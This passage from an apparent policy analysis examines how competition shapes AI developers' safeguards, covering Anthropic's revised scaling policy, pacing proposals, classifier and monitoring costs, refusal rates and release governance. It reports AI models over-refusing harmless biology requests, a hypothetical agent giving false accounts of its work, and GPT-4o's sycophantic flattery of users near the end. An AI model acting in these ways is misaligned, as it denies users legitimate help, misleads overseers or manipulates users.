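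The argument gets worse when companies respond to one another. Suppose all five begin with strong safeguards and each adds 0.2 points, for a total of 1 point. They then drop those safeguards one after another, until each company adds 1 point.

| Companies that have relaxed | Total risk | Latest increase, compared with the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 80% |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 44% |
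| 3 | 3.4 points | 31% |
| 4 | 4.2 points | 24% |
| 5 | 5.0 points | 19% |

Every company adds the same 0.8 points, but each addition looks smaller than the last because the baseline has grown, so the excuse becomes more convincing as the danger increases. If the first company's decision prompted the other four to follow, its real marginal risk was 4 points, five times the amount it counted.

Williams and colleagues describe a fast version of this, in which one defector leads many companies to lower their safeguards at once, and a slow version, in which each small increase in risk goes unnoticed. Restraint can spread too, so a company that keeps its safeguards may prevent more than its own 0.8 points. The marginal argument therefore depends in each case on predicting what rivals will do, and a company that wants to relax its safeguards is poorly placed to predict that impartially.

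### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic might loosen these restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

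In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI commentary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Many people took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

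Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies gave unclear results and finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which called its own highest standard of security against model theft "currently not possible".

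Not all of these reasons concern competitors. The original policy would have required even a company with no rivals to pause if nobody could build a safeguard. Being unable to build one became a reason to drop the promise only when combined with the belief that pausing while competitors continued would do harm.

Anthropic's old policy committed it to bringing its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now makes a collective-action argument. It argues that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that one developer pausing alone could increase that risk by letting those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

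Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed its starting point for future ones. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong requirements, which it could lower if rivals lagged. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same safeguards, but the starting point matters because evidence about rivals is usually poor. Without that evidence, the old policy called for stronger safeguards than the new one does.

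### Three scenarios and a gap

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors. Their substance did not change in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must believe | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
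| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

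A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so the first two commitments apply only around that point, which may be close. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But Anthropic clarified in July that a speed-up from AI doesn't cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

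The table does not cover a close rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although the race models suggest that this is when companies take the most risk. The first scenario may be rare or brief, since leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. A single careless competitor is enough to rule out the second. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

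The policy makes the marginal argument harder to use. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each risk report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report. If Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies even partly on the argument that its own share is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

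This brings in trustees who have no financial stake in the company. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so management is probably the first to decide whether the role was "major".

### Whether a moving limit is a limit

Critics object that Anthropic's limit holds only when keeping it is easy, because the company is ahead or its rivals are just as careful. A limit is meant to rule out choices that will look attractive later, and a company will be tempted to continue precisely when the race is close. Williams and Freund add that, under the old promise, releasing an inadequately protected model would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved others to act. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also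 fear that other companies will cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own commitments, without copying its risk reports.

The reply is that a promise the company won't keep is worse than none. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to agree. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have lost the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but then it would have had an incentive to claim that its share of the risk was small even when it wasn't. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. Williams and Freund preferred the remaining option, dropping the promise and explaining why. They had thought a real pause unlikely anyway.

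The reply works well as a criticism of the old policy, which was never as firm as it looked, but is less convincing as a defence of how little replaced it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or money for its safety goals, or required the Board to approve models above some level of capability. It could have done either and kept its place at the frontier. Publicly declining to promise a pause, though candid, could also make joint restraint a little less likely, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm may race simply because it expects its rival to.

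Anthropic has slowed down since it dropped the promise. It delayed its next model by six weeks and, according to Johnson, paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Neither step depended on a rival doing the same. But Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI*. Rivals therefore can't count on them lasting.

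Another of these measures gives a rare indication of how much competition loosens a limit. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, although safety research can begin at once. The Straits Times notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for a rule binding every frontier developer, four to six times as long as the company's own limit. Some of that difference may reflect caution about an untested practice, since Amodei says the wait could grow.

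### Proposals for a shared limit

When a limit binds every developer, none can justify loosening it by citing a laxer rival. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.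 A waiting period would slow the use of AI to build its successors, and capability thresholds would stop models whose safety had not improved to match.

Pacing could work by limiting the computing used for AI research, or by blocking models until their safeguards are ready. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it rewards developers for making their models safer. He suggested that a federal centre for super intelligence standards could decide when a pause was warranted. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

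Until there is a law, Amodei relies on what he calls a Race to the Top, in which careful practices attract recruits and customers and competitors copy them. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off. He argues that rivals copy the racing along with the safety practices, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate.

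In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning. A slowdown that preserved every company's position would suit the leader. That gives outsiders a reason to want an independent body in charge, but it doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea.

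Any joint limit needs a way to tell whether companies are obeying it. In an earlier proposal reported by Scientific American, Anthropic accepted that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

OpenAI has proposed something to measure. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that their suggested yardstick, which came from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

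(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A measure like this is appealing because it is a single number that outsiders could calculate on text no developer had seen.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but raised three objections. First, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one could do a week's programming alone. Second, developers could easily game the measure, for instance by training a model to predict the test text slightly worse without making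 it less capable. Third, a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, because this training can make a model more capable without improving its predictions.

The last objection is the most damaging because developers could fully comply with the limit while their models became more dangerous. Adding tests of what models can do would help, but would bring back the ambiguous results that Anthropic gave as a reason for abandoning its promise to pause.

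## What safeguards cost in computing, time and usefulness

A developer that keeps to a limit, whether it set the limit alone or agreed it with rivals, needs safeguards to stay within it. The race models represented the burden of these safeguards as lost speed and assumed its size. In practice, safeguards use computing, turn away legitimate requests, slow down answers, occupy staff and delay releases. Developers have published figures for computing and refusals but have mostly just described the other effects.

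### Computing

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, including during tests and reinforcement learning. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. More thorough investigators need more computing, which may be why the percentage varies substantially between kinds of work.

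OpenAI did not explain how it reached its 20 per cent estimate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that it also didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2 per cent to OpenAI's computing if the monitored work were a tenth of the total, and 10 per cent if it were half. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra, but has said only that this takes significant computing, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models.

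An older figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that checks content against written policies. In some launches, this kind of checking took up to 16 per cent of total computing. Because this is a share of the total rather than an increase, the two figures are closer than they look. A safeguard that adds 20 per cent to a bill makes up 16.7 per cent of the new total. But the 16 per cent is a maximum, from launches where OpenAI began with strict policies that it expected to adjust later.

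Anthropic has explained its numbers more fully. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen conversations for help with weapons. They are trained on examples that another model generated from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported the costs of the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported those of a successor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two.

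| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Basis of that figure | Estimated costs per token, on a random sample of customers' queries | Estimate for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Basis of that figure | 5,000 randomly chosen conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

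Most of the saving came from reserving the most thorough check for suspicious conversations. Anthropic first made the classifier more thorough by having it read each answer together with the question, which increased the compute needed for classification by half. It then added a smaller classifier that uses about a third as much compute and screens all traffic, passing only the most suspicious tenth or so to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the two together use an average of a third of a unit plus a tenth, or 0.43 units. With newer models and more efficient software, the total saving was a factor of 5.4. Anthropic later replaced the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute, and it brought the total saving to a factor of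 more than 40.

These percentages are estimates, not measurements, of the extra computing the classifiers need. Sharma and colleagues assumed an efficient implementation. The percentages also depend on the model being guarded, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the computing of a larger model. The first version guarded a mid-sized model, while the 1 per cent figure is for a larger, more expensive one.

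Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave a higher figure in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that classifiers against biological weapons make up close to 5 per cent of total inference costs for some models, which he did not name, and that this cuts into Anthropic's margins. If a company spent $50 on inference for every $100 of revenue, classifiers at 5 per cent would cost it $2.50. A rival that dropped them could keep that money or cut its prices. Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers, since nothing requires them to keep them.

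### Legitimate requests refused

The first version's 0.38 per cent corresponds to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent from sampling error alone. The 0.38 per cent also covers only classifiers for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the classifiers refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. The successor's 0.05 per cent covers all four types of weapon, so the improvement was probably larger than the usual comparison suggests. The 0.05 per cent comes from a trial in which the classifiers flagged real conversations without blocking them.

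Such averages don't show which users face the most extra refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those. An average of 0.38 per cent would then mean extra refusals in 38 per cent of chemistry conversations, enough for a chemist to reasonably call the product broken.

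Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came close to this for biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls falling back, or a fallback. Even so, more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback, according to Anthropic figures in WinBuzzer (2026).

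That leaves up to 5 per cent of sessions with at least one fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent because the units differ. If each request had a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering a fallback, a session of 50 requests would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing one. Some of the blocked requests will have been dangerous, and a fallback still gives the user an answer.

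Anthropic has announced other increases in refusals without publishing measurements of them. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding, but gives no rate. On its help page for Fable 5.2 and earlier versions, the company still promises fewer false alarms "than there are today".

A safeguard can also reduce users' trust in a company, especially if it is hidden from them. Anthropic at first weakened the help Fable 5 gave with building frontier language models, and didn't tell users. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but researchers were among those most likely to encounter it, and they objected strongly. Anthropic made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

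### Slower answers, staff and delay

When a safety check needs the complete answer, the user sees a blank screen until the model has finished writing, which might take ten seconds. Anthropic's output classifier instead scores the text as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high, though by then the user has seen the beginning. OpenAI runs some of its slower checks in parallel with the answer and can step in afterwards if they find a problem. Both arrangements shorten the wait but leave some chance that harmful text gets out. Sharma and colleagues list showing the first word quickly among their requirements, and OpenAI acknowledges that Safety Reasoner takes time, but neither gives the delay in seconds.

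Staff costs are even less clear. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It did not say, even roughly, how large the team was, or what the people it moved would otherwise have done.

OpenAI said how long some of its delays lasted, but not how much money they cost. It paused reinforcement learning on its upcoming models for two weeks in summer 2026, and said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The financial cost of a delay depends on how much a new model would have earned, which even OpenAI can only guess.

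Developers can sometimes release a model sooner by using a cruder safeguard that refuses more requests. Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until its biology safeguards were more precise would have delayed it by "weeks or months". A better classifier arrived on 7 August, about eight weeks after the launch. Suppose the model earned $50 million a week and biology accounted for 4 per cent of that. Blocking biology requests for eight weeks would cost $16 million in sales, while withholding the whole model would cost $400 million. A crude safeguard can therefore cost the developer less than waiting for a precise one. Biologists are affected most because the model refuses their requests, and the public is exposed to any risk the crude safeguard misses in the meantime.

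### Where to set the blocking threshold

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the company has to decide how likely is too likely. Let *p* be that probability, *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate request and *H* the harm of answering a bad one. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the refusal is a mistake only if the request was legitimate. The company should block the request when

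*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose two companies use the same classifier and believe its estimates. Both value the loss from refusing a harmless request, *C*, at 1 unit, but one values the harm from answering a harmful request, *H*, at 10,000 units and the other at 100. The first company refuses requests when the chance of harm is above about 0.01 per cent, and the second when it is above about 1 per cent. Now take 1,000 requests that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful, so that on average one of them is. Refusing them all loses 999 units in disappointed customers. The first company blocks them because it expects to prevent 10,000 units of harm, while the second answers them because it would prevent only 100.

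Companies can agree about the harm and still make different choices. As in the acceptance rule, a company that looks only at its own losses counts just the share of *H* it expects to bear.

| Company | *C* | Harm it counts | Threshold | Request with a 0.1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts a severe harm in full | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | Block |
| Thinks the harm is moderate | 1 | 100 | 1% | Answer |
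| Agrees that it is severe, but expects to pay 1% of it | 1 | 100 | 1% | Answer |
| Counts a severe harm in full, and offers a weaker model instead of a refusal | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.001% | Block |

The last row helps to explain Fable 5's safeguards. If a fallback annoys users a tenth as much as a refusal, the threshold drops to about a tenth of what it was, provided that the weaker model can't do the same harm. Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards than for any earlier launch. Under the formula, a larger margin makes sense even if a company's view of the danger hasn't changed.

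In practice, nobody has the numbers needed to use the formula. A company checking whether requests scored at 0.01 per cent really are harmful once in 10,000 times would have to examine about 100,000 of them to find roughly ten harmful ones. *H* is also hard to estimate for a single request. Someone making a weapon would need many answers, so each answer causes only part of the harm. Refusing one request also prevents only part of it, because the person may try again.

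Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on a collection of everyday conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. This avoided having to decide how bad a harmful answer is compared with a mistaken refusal, but any threshold implies such a comparison. A company that blocks every request with at least a 0.1 per cent probability of being harmful is acting as though one harmful answer were as bad as 999 mistaken refusals. If the company published that ratio, outsiders would learn more about its risk tolerance than they would from its refusal rate, which also depends on who its customers are and how good its classifier is.

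### The frontier between safety and usefulness

Every possible set of safeguards can be plotted as a point on a chart of safety against usefulness. The frontier is made up of the points where neither can be improved without reducing the other. A company inside the frontier can have more of both, but a company on it has to give up some of one to gain more of the other, for example by moving the blocking threshold.

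Anthropic's early prototype had a lot of room to improve in both protection and usefulness. It refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic because its designers had put protection first. Their improved method cut this to the 1.74 per cent mentioned above, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded against it. Those attacks had been aimed at the prototype, however, so the new system may have had an easier test. The new system was better on both counts, so preferring it required no value judgement.

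Research can reduce what a company has to give up for a given level of safety. When Anthropic found that it could read warning signs from its model's internal activity with almost no extra computing, it could add protection that would previously have required too much. Knowing more about users can also help. A question about a toxin might have a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful when it comes from an anonymous user and a 0.001 per cent chance when it comes from a verified pharmacologist. With a threshold of 0.01 per cent, the company would refuse the anonymous user and answer the pharmacologist without accepting more risk. Anthropic already runs a verification programme for life scientists, though verifying people has its own drawbacks.

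Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has improved the trade-off between safety and usefulness or only given up some of one for more of the other. Anthropic's August update cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent in its own testing. The company rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and checked that it would still "generally trigger" for dangerous material, which suggests that the classifier itself improved. The update also narrowed the safety margin, which on its own would let more requests through. Separating the two effects would require the number of dangerous requests the classifier missed before and after the update, which Anthropic's announcement does not include.

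*BioFirewall* (2026), an independent study of safety screening for genetic design, recorded how often three of Anthropic's models refused to work with biological sequences.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 looks more cautious than Opus 4.8, but it also seems to make a worse trade-off between refusing toxins and answering harmless requests. If Opus 4.8 also refused, at random, 27 per cent of the requests it would have answered, it would refuse about 83 per cent of toxins and 32 per cent of harmless sequences. That would match Sonnet 5's refusal rate for toxins with fewer refusals of harmless sequences, which puts Sonnet 5 inside the frontier on this task. The margin is small and the toxin figures are uncertain by several points either way, so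 another sample could reverse the result. *BioFirewall* also warns that a refusal doesn't show that a model recognised the danger.

A high refusal rate is ambiguous evidence of low risk tolerance. The company may be more worried about harm than its rivals are, or its classifiers may be worse at distinguishing toxins from harmless proteins.

### Does safety training make models less capable?

Classifiers run alongside a model without changing it, so they don't reduce its ability on the requests they let through. Safety training changes the model itself and can damage skills unrelated to danger. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. A model that falls from 80 to 77 per cent on a reasoning test has a safety tax of 3 points. If its score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero.

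This definition is clear, but it counts a gain as a tax of zero. If a model lost 2 points on one test and gained 2 on another, its average score would not change, yet its average tax would be 1 point. The definition also requires scores from before safety training. Outsiders can get those only when a developer releases both versions of a model or when they do the safety training themselves, so most of the academic evidence comes from open models and may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

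Several studies have found that safety training can disrupt a model's reasoning, an effect called the "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews such work and also describes the reverse, in which training a model on worked reasoning severely weakened its safety. A developer that measured only the effect of safety training on reasoning would miss this second conflict. Researchers have reduced the safety tax by using shorter reasoning examples in safety training and by freezing the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning.

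But the loss isn't inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, concludes that its size depends on how researchers train and test the model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models its safety policies directly and has them reason about how to apply them. It reports that these models are more capable than its earlier ones and also safer in several ways. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models of different sizes, and the three that best resisted harmful requests were all reasoning models.

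In these cases a gain in ability seems to have helped safety, because a model that can think through a request can better judge it. But the comparisons don't isolate how much ability is lost to safety training, since the models also differed in many other ways. A model that improved overall might have improved more without that training. The comparisons show at most that a developer can improve safety and ability together, as we would expect of a company that is inside the frontier or whose research is moving it.

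### How much developers spend on safety

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of its resources each developer gives to safety. The computing figures above cover particular safeguards and leave out research, testing and security. Statements about totals are less precise. Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no number in the remark, which Mowshowitz quotes.

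| Resource | What companies have disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | OpenAI: about 20% of monitored inference, and up to 16% of total computing in some launches. Anthropic: classifiers at about 1% extra, or close to 5% of inference costs for some models | The share of all computing, including research and training |
| Staff | Anthropic: twice as many people on cybersecurity safeguards before Fable 5, and more than 100 moved to safety work in the autumn | The size of the teams before and after, and how long people stay |
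| Money | OpenAI: "great cost" for securing its research systems | A sum, and any total budget for safety |

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies about their safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. The other four, including xAI and DeepSeek, did not. The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but because xAI didn't reply, it could have safety staff that outsiders don't know about. The replies are also self-reported, and companies with better practices had more reason to respond.

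Even with better disclosure, companies would still have to decide what counts as safety work. An engineer who stops outsiders from stealing a model protects both the public and the company's property. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and also helps sell subscriptions. One company could count all of this work and report that 30 per cent of its staff work on safety, while another with identical teams could count only research on catastrophic risks and report 5 per cent.

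A larger share would not necessarily mean lower risk either. When Anthropic cut the computing for its classifiers from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent, a table of safety spending would have made it look as though the company was doing much less, even though the new system protected better. A company could also rank higher in that table by running an inefficient monitor. Spending is the strongest evidence of risk tolerance when a company keeps paying for a safeguard that it could drop without anyone noticing, but such spending is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

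## Who decides on a release, and how conflicting goals are settled

Safeguards inside a company often burden people who didn't ask for them. An extra month of testing reassures the safety staff, but it delays the sales team's launch and may use computing that researchers had planned to use. Someone has to choose between these competing interests. Two companies with the same test results can choose differently because a different kind of person makes the final decision, or because that person follows a different rule.

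### OpenAI's path from test to launch

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff compile the results of a model's automated tests into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, the risk that would remain and any weaknesses in the evidence. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones.

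The group can't stop a launch. It makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone they designate, who accepts the remaining risk and makes the final decision. That person can also decide without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. To stay on, a member who keeps recommending delay must therefore be reappointed by the leaders whose launches they want to delay. OpenAI also wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable, since a committee could always ask for another test, but it only pushes the group to ask for less.

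The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's Board can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision. However, OpenAI can launch a model without waiting for the Board's approval. If the Board reverses the decision after launch, OpenAI can take the model off its servers but can't undo harm already done.

Advice can still constrain a chief executive. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation on a model. If the chief executive overruled the group, the Board, and perhaps a court, could find the written record. A company that released a model against its own experts' written advice might expect to pay for more of any resulting harm, which would raise *s* in the acceptance rule.

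### Two signatures at Anthropic

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft each risk report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to approve the report and how it should affect development and release. The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust later receive the report and the internal criticism. Because these reports don't come out with every model, the officer's separate duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions may matter more for a particular launch.

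On paper, this gives Anthropic's officer more power than OpenAI's advisory group, since the officer's approval is required. But the officer is an employee, and the procedure has no rule for settling disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

The value of a second signature depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly approve 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10 per cent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, a company that requires both signatures approves only 4 per cent of dangerous models but rejects 19 per cent of safe ones. If both people rely on the same summary of the same tests, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second signature adds little.

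The Trust has a say over reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, and it can also request an outside review of any risk report. It must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic must also commission a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, which can embarrass the company, but they can't block a release.

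Google has used committees with more formal authority. Its plan, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), was for governance bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. This wording left Google free to choose which body. Approving the response also may not amount to approving the launch.

| Who | Power over a release |
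|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends |
| OpenAI's chief executive, or a designated person | Decides, with or without the group's advice |
| OpenAI's Board | Can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide together |
| Anthropic's Board and Trust | Usually learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major role |
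| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Publish criticism |
| Google's councils (2025) | Approve the response to a dangerous capability |

### Four ways to settle a conflict

These procedures establish who decides, but they leave a lot of freedom over how to weigh one goal against another. A company can set a minimum that every model must meet, add up weighted advantages and disadvantages, deal with one goal at a time, or pass the conflict up to a senior person.

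Dealing with one goal at a time may be the most common way to handle conflicting goals. Richard Cyert and James March described this method in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), arguing that firms seldom fully resolve the conflicts between their goals. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers will often do first one and then the other. Because it never has to compare the two goals directly, it can leave the conflict unresolved for years.

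Imagine a company whose AI agent completes 60 per cent of long office tasks and gives a false account of its work in 2 per cent of them. A new version completes 75 per cent but gives a false account in 4 per cent. The company could reach four different answers from these results:

| Method | How the company applies it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | No model may give a false account in more than 3% of tasks | Hold it back |
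| Weighted sum | One extra point of false accounts cancels out five extra points of completed tasks | Release it |
| One goal at a time | This quarter's goal is capability, and next quarter's is honesty | Release it now and repair it later |
| Escalation | The chief executive hears from both the product team and the safety team | Release it only to customers who can check its work |

A fixed minimum is the hardest of these to argue away under pressure, because no gain in capability can make up for missing it. But a tiny difference in a score can decide the outcome, and scores are partly luck. A model whose true rate of false accounts was 3.5 per cent would have about a one in five chance of scoring 3 per cent or less on a test of 1,000 tasks. If the company built five such versions and tested each once, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 70 per cent, so a minimum needs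 a rule about retesting.

With a weighted sum, the new agent gains 15 points for completing more tasks and loses 10 for the extra false accounts, so the company releases it. If one point of false accounts had cancelled out ten points of completed tasks, the company would have held it back. The method counts every measured goal, but a large enough gain on one can outweigh almost any loss on another. With the weights in the table, an agent that completed every task would be worth releasing even if it gave false accounts in nearly 10 per cent of them. A goal that nobody has measured gets a weight of zero, however important the company thinks it is.

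Handling the goals in turn works well if the repair follows and the harm in the meantime is small. But suppose each release adds 2 percentage points to the rate of false accounts and each repair removes only 1, because by then the firm has turned back to capability. After four rounds the rate has risen from 2 to 6 per cent, although nobody decided to accept that rate.

Escalating a conflict brings in a senior person who can see the whole company and devise a compromise. But the decision then depends on that person's temperament, who briefed them and how much time they had. They still need some way to weigh the goals, so escalation may only mean that they choose among the other methods more privately.

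Companies mix these methods. OpenAI's framework appears to set a fixed minimum, but the minimum isn't defined numerically, so difficult cases go to the chief executive.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had good test scores but made a few people uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what followed. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

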